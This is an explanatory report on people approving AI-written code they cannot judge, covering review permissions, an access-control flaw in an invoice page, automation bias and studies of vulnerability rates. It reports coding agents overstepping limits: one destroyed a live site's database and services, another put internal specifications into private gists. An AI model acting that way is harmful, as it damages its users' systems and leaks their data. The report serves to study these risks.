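# Non-expert approval of AI-generated code in organizations

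## What does it mean to approve code, and who is a non-expert approver?

Most organizations that build software control who may accept changes to it. Someone writes new code, someone reviews it, and a person with the right permission approves it for the program that customers or staff use. Non-expert approval means that this person cannot judge whether the code is correct and secure. AI tools have made this more likely because people can now get working code by describing what they want in ordinary language.

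AI already writes a large share of new code at some of the biggest software companies. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI generates 75% of all new code at Google, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approve it. A year earlier, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in some of the company's repositories, which store a program's code and its history. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites both figures but warns that they are different measurements. Neither figure measures how well the people who accepted the code understood it.

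### From a prompt to the live system

A product manager decides what a product should do and usually does not write its code. For example, a product manager at a company that bills its customers every month might want a page where customers can view their invoices. The manager types a request, called the *prompt*, into a coding agent, which is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and proposes or makes changes with little step-by-step direction. The agent reads the existing program and writes the *generated code*: a screen that lists the customer's invoices, and server code that fetches an invoice from the database when the customer clicks on it. The manager can open a preview, a test copy of the page, in a browser.

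The agent next opens a *pull request*, a proposed code change submitted for review before it joins the main code. It lists the changed files and marks the added and removed lines. Opening it usually triggers *automated checks*, which are tests and scanners that run on every change and can block it. A test runs part of the program and compares the result with the expected one. Many scanners use static analysis, which searches the code for known faulty patterns without running it.

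The next step is *review*, in which a person or program examines the change and comments on it. *Approval* is the decision that the change may go ahead, made by someone with the authority to decide. The *merge* accepts the pull request into the main code, and the *release* puts the merged code into production, the live system that customers or staff use. Some companies release every merge automatically. A founder working alone may skip all the steps between generating the code and releasing it.

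*Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026), from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, describes the early part of this path, in which users prompt the tool, give feedback on its outputs and "decide whether to approve its suggestions". It uses "vibe coding" to mean any generation of code from plain-language instructions. A narrower sense is more useful here: building software by describing the wanted result to an AI and accepting its code largely unread. The Centre notes that people with limited programming experience can build projects this way, but that secure, production-ready code still takes technical expertise. It advises organizations to raise their review, testing and approval requirements with the risk of what they are building. A page that shows customers' invoices is much riskier than an internal tool with no sensitive data.

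Coding agents may also ask for approval while they work, such as permission to run a command, open a file or install a package of outside code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) separates these action approvals from code review, because the effects of an action may never appear in the resulting code. An agent could delete a database and then submit a flawless pull request. The same person often makes both kinds of decision within one task, and may be careful about one but not the other.

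### Reviewing and approving

Reviewing a change means examining it, but an approver only needs the power to accept it and may not have examined anything. Everyday speech and the buttons on the screen do not distinguish reviewing from approving.

On GitHub, a widely used service for storing code and managing changes to it, anyone with read access to a repository can review a proposed change. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, the reviewer chooses to comment, approve or request changes. A reviewer who picks "approve" is an approver in the sense that matters here only if the approval can affect whether the change is merged. Administrators can require approvals before a merge, usually through a protected branch, a copy of the code that accepts changes only after set conditions are met. If a repository requires approvals from people with write or administrator permission, other people's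 approvals don't affect whether the change can merge, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*.

This kind of permission is an account setting. An administrator can grant it for any reason, so it doesn't indicate what the account's owner knows. A marketing director with write access can supply the approval that allows a change to the invoice page to be merged, even if a security specialist with only read access has correctly requested changes, because the specialist's review doesn't block the merge. To approve, a reviewer chooses "Approve" and presses "Submit review". GitHub instructs reviewers to read the changes first, but a hurried approver can skip that step.

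GitHub rules out some approvals. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, and someone who assigned a task to GitHub's agent, Copilot, cannot approve the pull request that Copilot opens. Copilot's reviews do not count toward the required number of approvals. These rules bring in a second person, which helps, but that person may also be a non-expert, such as another product manager. Repository owners and administrators can also merge a change that nobody has approved, and in a start-up the administrator is quite likely to be the founder who wrote the prompt.

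In Google's account of its own practice, the written review procedure includes comprehension. A reviewer who is happy with a change marks it "looks good to me", and by default one such mark is enough. The author may then commit the change only after resolving all comments and getting the required approvals, including one for correctness and comprehension. Permission settings alone cannot ensure that an approver understands the code.

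### What is wrong with the invoice page

The product manager opens the preview and logs in as a test customer. The page lists three invoices. The manager clicks the first, and it opens with the right name and amount at a web address ending in `/invoices/1041`. The automated checks pass. The agent accurately summarizes its work as "Customers can now log in and view their invoices."

If the manager changed 1041 to 1042 in the address bar and pressed Enter, another customer's invoice would open.

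Any fault that makes software behave other than intended is a *defect*. A total in the wrong font is a defect, and so is a total that is wrong. A *vulnerability* is a defect that an attacker can exploit. The fault in the invoice page is a vulnerability of a particular type, an *access-control flaw*, which lets a user see or change what belongs to someone else. It comes down to a few missing words. To fetch an invoice, the server sends the database an instruction like this one:

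`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = 1041`

In English: find invoice 1041 and return everything in it. The number comes from the web address, which the customer controls. The instruction should have been closer to this:

`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = 1041 AND customer_id = 88`

Here 88 is the logged-in customer's number, which the server takes from the login, never from the address. The extra condition makes a request for someone else's invoice return nothing. Without it, any logged-in customer can read every invoice in the table by trying each invoice number in turn.

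MITRE's *CWE-639*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes almost exactly this case. In its sample code, the page lists only the user's own invoices, but the code behind the page never checks who owns the one requested. The same code does guard against SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through a form field. The flaw is also called insecure direct object reference (IDOR) or broken object level authorization (BOLA), though MITRE notes that the three terms differ slightly in scope. The entry dates from 2008, long before coding agents.

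Using the page as intended never reveals the flaw, because every link on the page contains the number of an invoice that belongs to the person clicking. For those numbers, the correct code and the faulty code return the same result. They differ only for numbers the page never offers. The manager and ten colleagues could click through the preview all afternoon without learning whether the code is faulty. According to Y-Security's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References* (2024), a tester has to get the number of an invoice that belongs to one test user, confirm that a second test user is not supposed to see it, and then request it as the second user. The manager could do this without programming, but would first have to know to check whether one user can open another's invoice.

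A manager who does stumble on the problem may well ask for the wrong fix. The obvious request is to make the numbers harder to guess, and typing 1042 would then show nothing. But the server must still confirm that the person asking owns the record, and CodePath's teaching guide *Insecure Direct Object Reference* treats disguised identifiers only as an extra layer of protection.

The flaw also occurs in real systems that hold more sensitive data than invoices. In *How a Blackstone real estate company exposed Social Security numbers*, Schapiro (2026) describes applying for a New York apartment through Beam Living, which the investment firm Blackstone owns. The web pages looked normal, so someone checking only the pages would have had no reason to object. Schapiro was also watching the browser's background requests, and one of them fetched an applicant's record by an identifier supplied in the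 request. An authorization flaw behind that request exposed applicants' dates of birth, addresses and the last digits of their Social Security numbers.

*The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), from the software security nonprofit OWASP, ranks broken access control first. On average, 3.73% of the applications tested had one or more of the 40 weaknesses in that category. The data come largely from security firms and cover more than 2.8 million applications, not limited to those with AI-generated code. OWASP says the data mostly reflect what the industry can test for automatically, so the figure is probably too low for flaws like this one, which a tester can't identify without knowing which customer owns which record.

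### Three ways to be a non-expert approver

A non-expert approver is someone who has the authority to accept a code change but cannot judge whether the code is correct and secure. This inability has at least three causes, which call for different remedies.

Some approvers cannot read code. The product manager can open the list of changed files, but the two database instructions above would look equally plausible to them. They can rely only on the preview, the green marks and the agent's own summary. More people are in this position as companies let staff outside engineering contribute code, and the stakes can be significant. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) follows an operator with no formal training in software engineering who used a coding agent as the main developer of a healthcare platform in live use. She could not have built the platform alone, and she could not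 realistically oversee it by reading all of its source code. She was not careless, and the study is largely about the other checks that developed around her.

Other approvers can read code but lack the security or system knowledge that the change needs. A junior engineer looks at the first database instruction, sees that it is valid and tidy, and does not think to ask whose invoice it returns. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee coding agents, described a similar problem: "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation". The participant accepted the code and ran the test cases. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites earlier research in which code reviewers already struggled most with understanding. It also cites a later study in which developers sometimes took passing tests as evidence that unfamiliar agent-written code was correct.

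In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis argues that programmers working without AI on unfamiliar code had to understand it before they could make progress. That requirement used to keep non-experts out, but AI has removed it. Someone reviewing an AI's change that has passed its automated checks can accept it while mistakenly believing they understand it. The product manager at least knows that they can't read the code, while the junior engineer may not know what they are missing. Spinellis expects junior programmers to be more at risk for this reason, though he bases this on general psychology about how badly people judge their own competence, not on measurements of code review.

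The remaining group has the skill to review the code but lacks time or context. A senior engineer with a dozen pull requests waiting could spot the missing condition by reading the right file for a minute, but doesn't read it. Another participant in *Looks Fine to Me* accepted generated code because redoing the work independently would have taken too long. A reviewer who has time may still lack context. For example, they may not know that the company's other pages rely on shared code that checks ownership, and that the new page bypasses it. In the past, the reviewer would have asked the author. *Agentic process evidence* notes that review and ownership rules relied on the author being available to answer questions, whereas an agent's session ends and leaves no colleague to ask.

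Whether an approver is a non-expert therefore depends on the change, and job title is a poor guide. The senior engineer may be an expert approver of the payment system and a non-expert approver of the invoice page on the same day. More time would help the engineer but not the product manager. *Looks Fine to Me* concludes that leaving final approval to users is not enough to establish meaningful responsibility, because they can keep the formal duty without understanding enough to carry it out. Its interviews show that this happens, but they cannot show how often.

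### Automation bias

One common explanation for bad approvals is automation bias, a term from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, including when people favor its output despite contradictory information. In practice, it means accepting the output without checking it as one otherwise would.

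The bias produces two kinds of error, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report to NASA on computer aids like those pilots use. People make a commission error when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it. Spinellis applies both terms to code, giving a duplicated routine as an example of a commission error and a missing test as an example of an omission error.

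Both can happen on the invoice page. Suppose the agent's summary adds that "access is restricted to the account holder," and the senior engineer relies on that sentence and approves the code without opening the file. Accepting a wrong suggestion like this is a commission error, or over-compliance. Suppose instead that the agent makes no such claim, the scanner raises no warning, and the engineer concludes from this that there is nothing to find. That is an omission error. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, also covers complacency, a related problem that sets in when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. An engineer with a dozen pull requests waiting could also become complacent.

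Experiments are needed to show how much automation bias explains, but by definition it applies only to people who could have checked the work and would have done so without the machine. The engineer who skips the file fits this definition well. The product manager mostly does not, because someone who has never heard that a customer can edit the number in a web address would not know to check what happens when one does. Warning that manager against trusting the AI too much would probably lead to more clicking through the preview, where both versions of the page look the same.

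## How does approval authority reach people who cannot evaluate the code?

The product manager in the invoice example can expose customers' data only because someone gave them the power to accept the page. People who cannot judge code usually get this power as a side effect of a company changing who may use a tool or how fast a team should work.

### Platforms where the builder publishes

On an app-building platform, a person describes an app, the platform generates and hosts it, and the same person publishes it without a pull request or approval from a second account. A marketing manager who builds an event sign-up page this way is both its author and its approver, and may not think of publishing it as approving code.

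A company can therefore have strict rules for its main repository and none that cover these apps. Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, told TechTarget that unsanctioned AI tools skip the company controls "which assume that there is a review". The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026) reports that the security vendor Red Access found more than 380,000 publicly accessible web assets on the leading platforms. Roughly 5,000 looked corporate, and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. Red Access counted only what anyone on the internet could open, so the figures don't show what share of all company-built apps leak.

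The 2026 surveys mostly cover people who already ship code, so they are a poor guide to how many organizations let non-developers do it. Gillespie (2026), in *34% of people shipping software using AI tools have no formal programming*, reports on 818 US workers who had all built or deployed a working tool with AI in the previous year. About a third had never studied programming at college or worked as a developer, and 56% of that third, or roughly 19% of the sample, build things that customers or the public see. Zapier, which commissioned the survey, sells software that connects such tools to company systems. Nokod, which sells security for business-built apps, reports that business users outnumber professional developers by as much as 10 to 1 in some organizations (TechIntelPro, *Nokod Releases 2026 State of Security in AI Agents Survey*, 2026). That figure is a maximum, so it is little guide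 to the ratio at a typical company.

*How Businesses Are Using Vibe Coding and the Risks They Face*, an August 2026 survey by the web-hosting company 20i, covers 600 US non-developers. Before publishing, 61% test their AI-generated code themselves, 31.5% have a professional developer check it, and 9.3% don't verify it at all (the categories overlap). Only 26% said their organization had a formal policy on AI-assisted coding.

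chiefmartec's *Vibe coding in marketing* found a formal policy far more often, at 83%, among 302 marketing leaders. But all of them worked at software companies and already used these tools, so they are probably among the best-governed users anywhere. Only 17% said they were building apps for customers; most of the work was internal, such as moving data between marketing systems. chiefmartec also makes the case for letting them build: most of these projects are small, and the people building them know the problem better than an outside developer would. That is a fair argument about usefulness. Knowing the marketing problem doesn't help anyone notice a missing ownership check, though, and the 17% are the people who most need to notice one.

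### Opening the repository to everyone

Some companies go further and let all staff change the main product. The most detailed account comes from epilot, a European company that sells software to energy companies. In *Our Entire Company Ships Code Now*, Kuosmanen describes how epilot in February 2026 opened all 219 of its repositories, with over a million lines of production code, to product managers, designers, project staff, customer success and support.

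Staff joined a shared Slack channel, tagged the agent and described the change they wanted in product language. The agent worked out which repositories to edit, wrote the code and opened a pull request, which produced a link to a live preview. Kuosmanen considers the preview essential because people who can't see and try their change "can't meaningfully contribute". However, the preview doesn't reveal the fault in the invoice page, which looks perfect there.

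In 60 days epilot merged 629 pull requests, 40 of them from 11 non-engineers. One product manager built automatic tagging for uploaded files, a feature he had specified three months earlier. Another shipped 13 changes to the messaging tools. A sales colleague delivered pivot tables that customers now use, and native speakers fixed 116 German translations with almost no help from engineering. Kuosmanen argues that the person closest to the customer can now help ship the solution, and that small fixes no longer wait for an engineer to be free. The translations are the clearest example because the native speakers were the experts in that work.

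A few weeks in, a non-engineer at epilot with full permission to push code straight to the repository bypassed the automated pipeline and deployed code to production without review. The deployment did no damage. epilot's agents already ran in isolated environments and could not reach production infrastructure or customer data, but the employee's own account had much broader permissions. The company then changed the permissions so that non-engineers and agents create pull requests, and engineers review and merge them. Nobody can push directly to protected branches. "We got lucky," Kuosmanen writes, and advises others to lock down merge and push permissions before opening access.

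After the change, non-engineers could still author code but could no longer approve it. This seems to have added little review work, since 40 pull requests in 60 days is less than one a day for a team of more than 40 engineers. Kuosmanen says the guardrails increased trust and use. The post shows that non-engineers can get useful features merged, but it gives no defect rate for the 40 changes, so it is unclear how sound those features are.

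Kuosmanen presents Intercom, which makes customer-service software, as part of the same shift, reporting that it gave over 1,000 non-engineers the coding agent Claude Code and that more than 300 use it weekly. Intercom's own account from March 2026 gives similar numbers but describes a different activity. Staff mostly publish charts, reports and small apps to an internal catalogue, which gained 330 pages in one week. One executive built a marketing calendar that his team now uses. Intercom's *2×*, from April, gives the company's total headcount as 1,305, including 473 in research and development, so "over 1,000 non-engineers" is probably a little high.

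Some Intercom employees outside engineering change the product itself. In December 2025, Intercom's *Fin Sunday Edition #5* said that all the company's designers had shipped code to production that year. By May 2026, Intercom expected designers to fix small bugs themselves, according to its Fin *Webinar Q&A*. When a reader asked whether non-engineers would eventually ship to production, Intercom replied that this was "already happening" and mentioned a director of tax who had shipped changes to the billing system. Intercom did not say who approved those changes.

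The Superhuman example is weaker evidence. It comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), an announcement of the agent OpenAI was selling, rather than from Superhuman. According to OpenAI, product managers at Superhuman contribute "lightweight code changes" without involving an engineer, except for code review. If so, the product managers did not gain the authority to approve code.

Designers at the data company Dune are another example. Most had never opened a terminal a year before they were pushing 5 to 15 pull requests a week, according to Dune's *200 PRs and counting*. *Revised rules of engineering leadership* suggests that much of the disagreement about "everyone codes" is a misunderstanding, because even at companies where everyone codes, the marketing team doesn't resize the servers. The important question is whether non-engineers have a safe boundary to work within, which epilot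 discovered for itself when someone crossed it.

### When the manager's yes is the only one left

Before AI, a manager usually confirmed that a feature was what the business wanted, and an engineer confirmed that the code was right. If an AI writes the code and no engineer reads it, the manager's confirmation alone counts as approval. The manager hasn't taken on a new duty and may not realize that no one else is checking the change.

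The evidence for this route is mostly indirect. In the 20i survey, 20.2% of non-developers said they ask a non-developer colleague for feedback on their AI-generated code. Managers and heads of department were among the largest groups of users, at 32.7%. A department head who builds a tool may already have the authority to approve its use in the department.

Even companies with many skilled engineers can let code through without an engineer reviewing it. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a team in which people may review pull requests but don't have to, because agents do almost all the reviewing. People mainly describe the task. Intercom reports that AI approved 19.2% of its merged pull requests with no human reviewer. The company started with low-risk changes, and 86% of these AI approvals were for 20 lines or fewer. Product managers also ship code there, so one of them could in principle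 put a small change live without any human having judged more than its purpose. A small change can still be wrong, as with the invoice page, which was missing only one condition.

### Juniors with senior work

Junior engineers often already had permission to approve changes, so they acquire authority less visibly, by being given harder work. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), engineers say that companies are giving junior or less technical staff tasks that senior engineers used to do. One London engineer said that much of the resulting work "was fairly bad quality, broke often", and that someone far better paid then had to fix it.

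Hanford (2026), in *96 Percent of Developers Don't Trust AI-Generated Code*, is more hopeful about the same shift. Early-career engineers used to get small, isolated tasks but now work across several systems and collaborate on AI-written pull requests. Hanford thinks this can speed up their development if they have mentors and learn what good software looks like before they supervise machines producing it. The argument depends heavily on those conditions, because a company that assigns the wider tasks without the mentoring gets a non-expert approver with an engineer's permissions. maestroai's *When craft meets non-determinism*, an interview-based piece about Superhuman, suggests that whole teams of less experienced engineers may be in this position without knowing it.

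Nolan cites a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly in which senior engineers shipped nearly 2.5 times as much AI-written code as juniors did.

### Permission prompts

When a coding agent asks for permission to act, the person using it answers, and nobody has to appoint them to that role. A designer who asked for a different button may have to decide whether the agent can overwrite a settings file, without an engineer seeing the request.

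Users can also change Claude Code's settings so that fewer actions need permission. Nolan notes that some people let the agent do more on its own because it saves time. This is tempting for users who can't evaluate the requests, since each one only delays them.

Programmers make mistakes here as well. Nolan describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop left the agent unable to tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. The agent destroyed the live site's network, services and database, including years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support, and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed safety checks by letting it both make and carry out the changes. A person answering a permission request in that situation would have needed to know which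 system the command would affect, which might not have been clear from its wording.

Other requests look harmless. Fin reports that Claude Code would "innocently exfiltrate internal info", for example by putting internal specifications into private gists, which are files stored on GitHub's servers. Fin restricted this early on. A user who was asked to allow a private note would have had little reason to object.

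### More changes than anyone can read

In the remaining route, the reviewer is qualified but has too much to review. According to a GitHub keynote slide shown by the programmer Willison, merged pull requests across the service rose steeply to 220 million a month in 2026. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that the company's merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74 while its engineers were trying to double their productivity. Incidents rose roughly in line with the number of changes.

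Targets can add to the pressure. Intercom measured merged pull requests per person in research and development and set out to double the figure within a year. Its managers knew the measure was imperfect and expected it to expose bottlenecks. One of the biggest was review. Intercom says in *AI is approving our pull requests* that people don't have the time or mental capacity to properly review the volume of code it now produces. Either the queue grows or reviewers start rubber-stamping: "Glancing at a diff, skimming the description, clicking approve." Intercom is arguing for AI approval, so it has a reason to make human review look bad, but the choice it describes does follow when code arrives faster than people can review it. The higher volume did not make its product less reliable by its own measure, since downtime from breaking code changes fell 35% as deployments doubled.

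In a survey by the Purple Book Community and the security vendor ArmorCode, 73% of respondents said AI-assisted development was outpacing what security teams can review (Security Boulevard, *Purple Book Community and ArmorCode Survey Flags Shadow AI, AI-Generated Code Risks*, 2026). An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether", though Amazon disputes reports that tie its recent outages to AI. The engineer's account is one person's impression, and it is harder to count how often code goes unreviewed because companies seldom publish their review records.

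### What open-source projects record

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied who reviews AI-written changes in open-source GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, which are users' bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity. Of 33,596 pull requests written by coding agents, 61% had no recorded review. Of those with a review, 59% had been reviewed only by AI.

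They then compared AI-written and human-written pull requests from the same projects.

| | AI-written, all projects | AI-written, same projects | Human-written, same projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Had any recorded review | 38.6% | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Had a human take part in review | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| **Of those reviewed:** | | | |
| AI only | 58.8% | 57.6% | 52.9% |
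| Humans only | 10.1% | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Humans and AI | 31.1% | 34.3% | 21.9% |

Within the same projects, AI-written changes were slightly more likely to get a review than human-written ones, and people took part in reviewing both about equally often. So the 61% mostly reflects which projects are in the larger sample. Outside the shared projects, about three-quarters of AI-written pull requests had no recorded review, which may reflect how those projects work as much as the use of AI.

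The kind of review does differ. Humans working alone handled 8% of the reviewed AI-written changes and 25% of the reviewed human-written ones. On AI-written changes, 26% of human comments gave instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Such instructions can be part of a careful review or all the reviewer does.

Duma and colleagues recorded "no review" when a maintainer read a change closely and approved it without comment, but recorded a human review when a reviewer typed only "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). They did not control for the size or complexity of the changes, or assess the quality of the code. They also did not separate merged pull requests from rejected ones, so an unreviewed pull request in their data was not necessarily accepted.

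For companies, the study is most useful as a warning about records. A dashboard could show 71% of AI-written changes as reviewed even though people took part in fewer than half of those reviews. The study can't show how often a company's approvers lack expertise, because a blank review record can mean different things in open-source projects and in companies. The person who merges a change to an open-source project is often the one who knows it best, and may need no written review to judge it. In a company, the approver might be a product manager, or people might approve changes without thought because a protected branch requires approval.

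### Distrust is not the same as checking

Surveys of professional developers show widespread doubt about AI-written code. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, stands to gain from that doubt. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), developers said that 42% of their code was AI-generated or AI-assisted, and 58% said they used AI for mission-critical services. Hanford, presenting the same survey, says 96% of developers do not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly. Sonar's *Developer Survey Report*, which covers companies with more than 1,000 employees, says that 69% "stop short of trusting" it. The two figures probably reflect different thresholds for trust.

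Neither shows how many developers verify the code before they commit it. Someone can doubt the code and still merge it when busy, and more than a third of the developers in the survey said AI-generated code takes more effort to review than human-written code. The large-company report also found that only 18% had well-defined guidelines or automated checks for AI-generated code. The people with the most doubts may therefore have to decide for themselves each time how much checking is enough.

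LeadDev's *AI-generated code sparks production confidence crisis* (2026) reports that 35% of teams use AI to write code but hold it back because they lack the confidence to release it safely. The figure comes from a survey of 309 engineering leaders and practitioners by Flux, which sells tools for seeing what has changed in a company's code. Holding code back is a sensible decision for an approver who can't assess it. Only 3.6% of respondents reported that AI-generated issues never reach production.

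## How often does AI-written code contain vulnerabilities and defects?

A non-expert approver can do little harm if the code is nearly always sound. Published figures for how often AI-written code contains vulnerabilities range from about one in eight to nine in ten. Much of that range arises because some researchers counted answers to test tasks, while others counted whole applications or individual changes.

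### Models given security-sensitive tasks

The simplest way to test a model is to give it a small programming task that has both a safe and an unsafe solution, and check which one it writes. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tested an early version of GitHub Copilot this way. About 40% of Copilot's answers contained vulnerabilities, according to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). Models have changed so much since then that the figure is mostly of historical interest.

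Veracode, which sells application security tools, has run a larger test of this type since 2025. Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reports that the first round covered more than 100 models and 80 tasks, and that the models introduced a vulnerability in 45% of cases. The share of tasks completed securely hardly changed over the next year. It was about 55% in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) and 56% in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July. On October 29, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain, to 62%. The failure rate on this test is therefore now 38%, and the widely quoted 45% is out of date.

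Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, notes that nearly all of the gain is in one type of flaw. Veracode had asked 18 models for ordinary code in four languages, without mentioning security, and checked it for four types of flaw. Between July and October, the pass rate stayed at about 87% for weak cryptography and 83% for SQL injection. It rose from 15% to 18% for cross-site scripting, in which a page runs a script that an attacker submitted as ordinary text. By elimination, the flaw behind most of the gain must be log injection, in which an attacker's text forges entries in the program's activity log. Models had passed only 12% of the log injection tasks in July.

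The best score has improved even less, rising by one point in a year. Veracode (2025) reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in November 2025, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol now share first place at 73%. Veracode presents the new score as breaking a previous high of 68%, despite its earlier 72% result. Veracode also tests a different group of models each time (11 in July and 18 in October), which could explain part of the rise in the average.

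Choosing a larger or more specialized model doesn't help much. In the July report, models built for coding had an average pass rate of 51%, compared with 52% for general-purpose models, and large models scored two points higher than small ones. Models that reason before answering did a little better, at 56% compared with 51% for the rest. The programming language made a bigger difference. Veracode found a pass rate of only 30% for Java.

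Veracode's tasks are well suited to comparing models, but agents now write whole files and modules. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested six agents on work of that size. They removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and asked the agents to write it again from a description that didn't mention security. Each vulnerability produced three tasks: filling in a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the program. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a real attack succeeded against it.

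The agents produced working code on 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks, but the code was both working and secure on only 16% to 25%. Claude Fable 5 did best. An approver who accepted all working code would have let the vulnerability through most of the time.

One of the failures shows how convincing insecure code can look. Kimi K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports uploaded files. It wrote 207 lines, ran 33 checks of its own, and fixed a fault they revealed. The code then passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used a file-reading function that lets an attacker create program objects of their choosing through an uploaded file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the safe version of the same function and passed all the tests.

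Wu and colleagues favored difficult cases, and in each one the original project had already contained the vulnerability, so the 25% is not an estimate for everyday code. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose model Qwen3.8-Max ranked in the middle of the six.

Other tests give similar or far better results, depending on the tasks. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Ilya Kabanov tested four models on 200 tasks from two existing benchmarks, and that 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and were free of the intended flaw. Checkmarx, an application security company, paid for the research but said it had no influence on the design or conclusions. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that Claude Code, running the Sonnet 5.5 model, wrote secure code in 87% of attempts on 48 tasks. The best and worst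 agents in Wu and colleagues' benchmark are only nine points apart, while the gap between the two benchmarks is about 60 points, so failure rates depend at least as much on the tasks as on the AI.

Newer models are better at writing code that works. In Kabanov's tests, the share of correct solutions rose from 44–61% for an earlier generation to 83–95%. The evidence for better security is much weaker and comes mainly from Veracode's last update. This is a problem for non-expert approvers, because code that works but is unsafe remains common even as visible failures become rarer.

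The code already in a company's repository also affects how secure an agent's new code is. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested agents on the same task in two versions of a real C or C++ project. Similar code elsewhere in the project was safe in one version and had a security flaw in the other. Across 20 pairs and five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share of secure answers was on average 35 percentage points lower in the flawed version. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%. The drop was only about 3 points when agents wrote a separate web application beside flawed ones that they didn't need to consult. A company with old, insecure code will therefore probably get less secure code from a model than the model's benchmark scores suggest.

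### Finished applications

A test task usually involves one security decision, while an application that stores customer data involves many. Deng and colleagues wanted to know how often at least one of these decisions is wrong in publicly accessible software.

Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for traces left by Claude Code and by Lovable, an app-building platform, and found 74,800 repositories. They removed tutorials, trivial projects and other unsuitable ones, then kept only those in which AI had written the first commit (a saved set of changes) and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. This left 9,041 applications, 96% of which were web applications. Of those web applications, 984 were live on the public internet, and the researchers audited a random 200 of these.

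Two AI agents examined each application, each with two different sets of security instructions, and together produced 11,150 raw reports. Merging reports of the same fault left 2,125 candidates. Another agent then checked whether an attacker could exploit each one, partly by sending harmless probes to the live site, and narrowed the list to 1,287. Two researchers separately reviewed these and kept only the 1,186 vulnerabilities that both considered exploitable.

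At least one vulnerability turned up in 182 of the 200 applications, or 91%, and the median among those was six. The reviewers rated 18% of the vulnerabilities critical, 47% high and only 9% low. The three commonest categories made up 60% of the total:

| Category | Vulnerabilities | Share of applications affected |
|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 64% |
| Injection, where the program treats a user's input as instructions | 199 | 54% |
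| Authentication failures, such as a login that doesn't properly check who the user is | 176 | 51.5% |

The audit seems to have missed few flaws. Two outside security researchers examined 20 of the applications without seeing its results and found nothing that the audit had missed. The same method found 96% of the known vulnerabilities in a practice application.

A figure of 91% is compatible with an AI that gets most individual decisions right. Suppose an application involves 50 security decisions and the AI gets each one right 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all 50 right is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so about 92% of such applications would have at least one flaw. These numbers are invented, and real mistakes tend to cluster, but a product can still be unsafe when nearly every part of it is fine.

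The study has no baseline of human-written applications. Deng and colleagues report OWASP's much lower figures beside their own, but warn that the two are not directly comparable. Four AI audits and two people searched each application, which is far more effort than OWASP's mostly automated tests involve. The same effort applied to 200 quickly built human-written applications might also have found many vulnerabilities. The sample is also limited to open-source projects, and the median project in the wider collection took about eight days from first to last commit. These projects are therefore more like a founder's first product, or an app that a marketing manager publishes alone, than the main repository of a company with engineers.

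Deng and colleagues also examined how each vulnerability arose. In 55% of cases, the code broke a security rule that the request hadn't stated, such as requiring the server to check that a user may see a record. Another 15% came from designs meant to make the application easy to demonstrate. One application stored secret login tokens in the browser and used Base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse, as encryption.

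### Does asking for secure code help?

A general request for security helps to some extent, as expected if most flaws come from unstated rules. Wu and colleagues reran four of their agents with one extra sentence asking for a secure implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6-Sol's share of working and secure code rose from 25% to 46%, two other models gained 16 to 17 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. More than half of every model's results were still insecure or broken.

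*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* found a much smaller gain for Claude Code, which was already doing well. Asking for security raised the share of secure code from 87% to 91%, but the share of working code fell from 94% to 89%. The share that was both secure and working rose by about one percentage point.

Deng and colleagues compared several kinds of request. They took 70 of the vulnerabilities from their audit, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. None of the requests mentioned the specific flaw. Each row below covers 210 runs:

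| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
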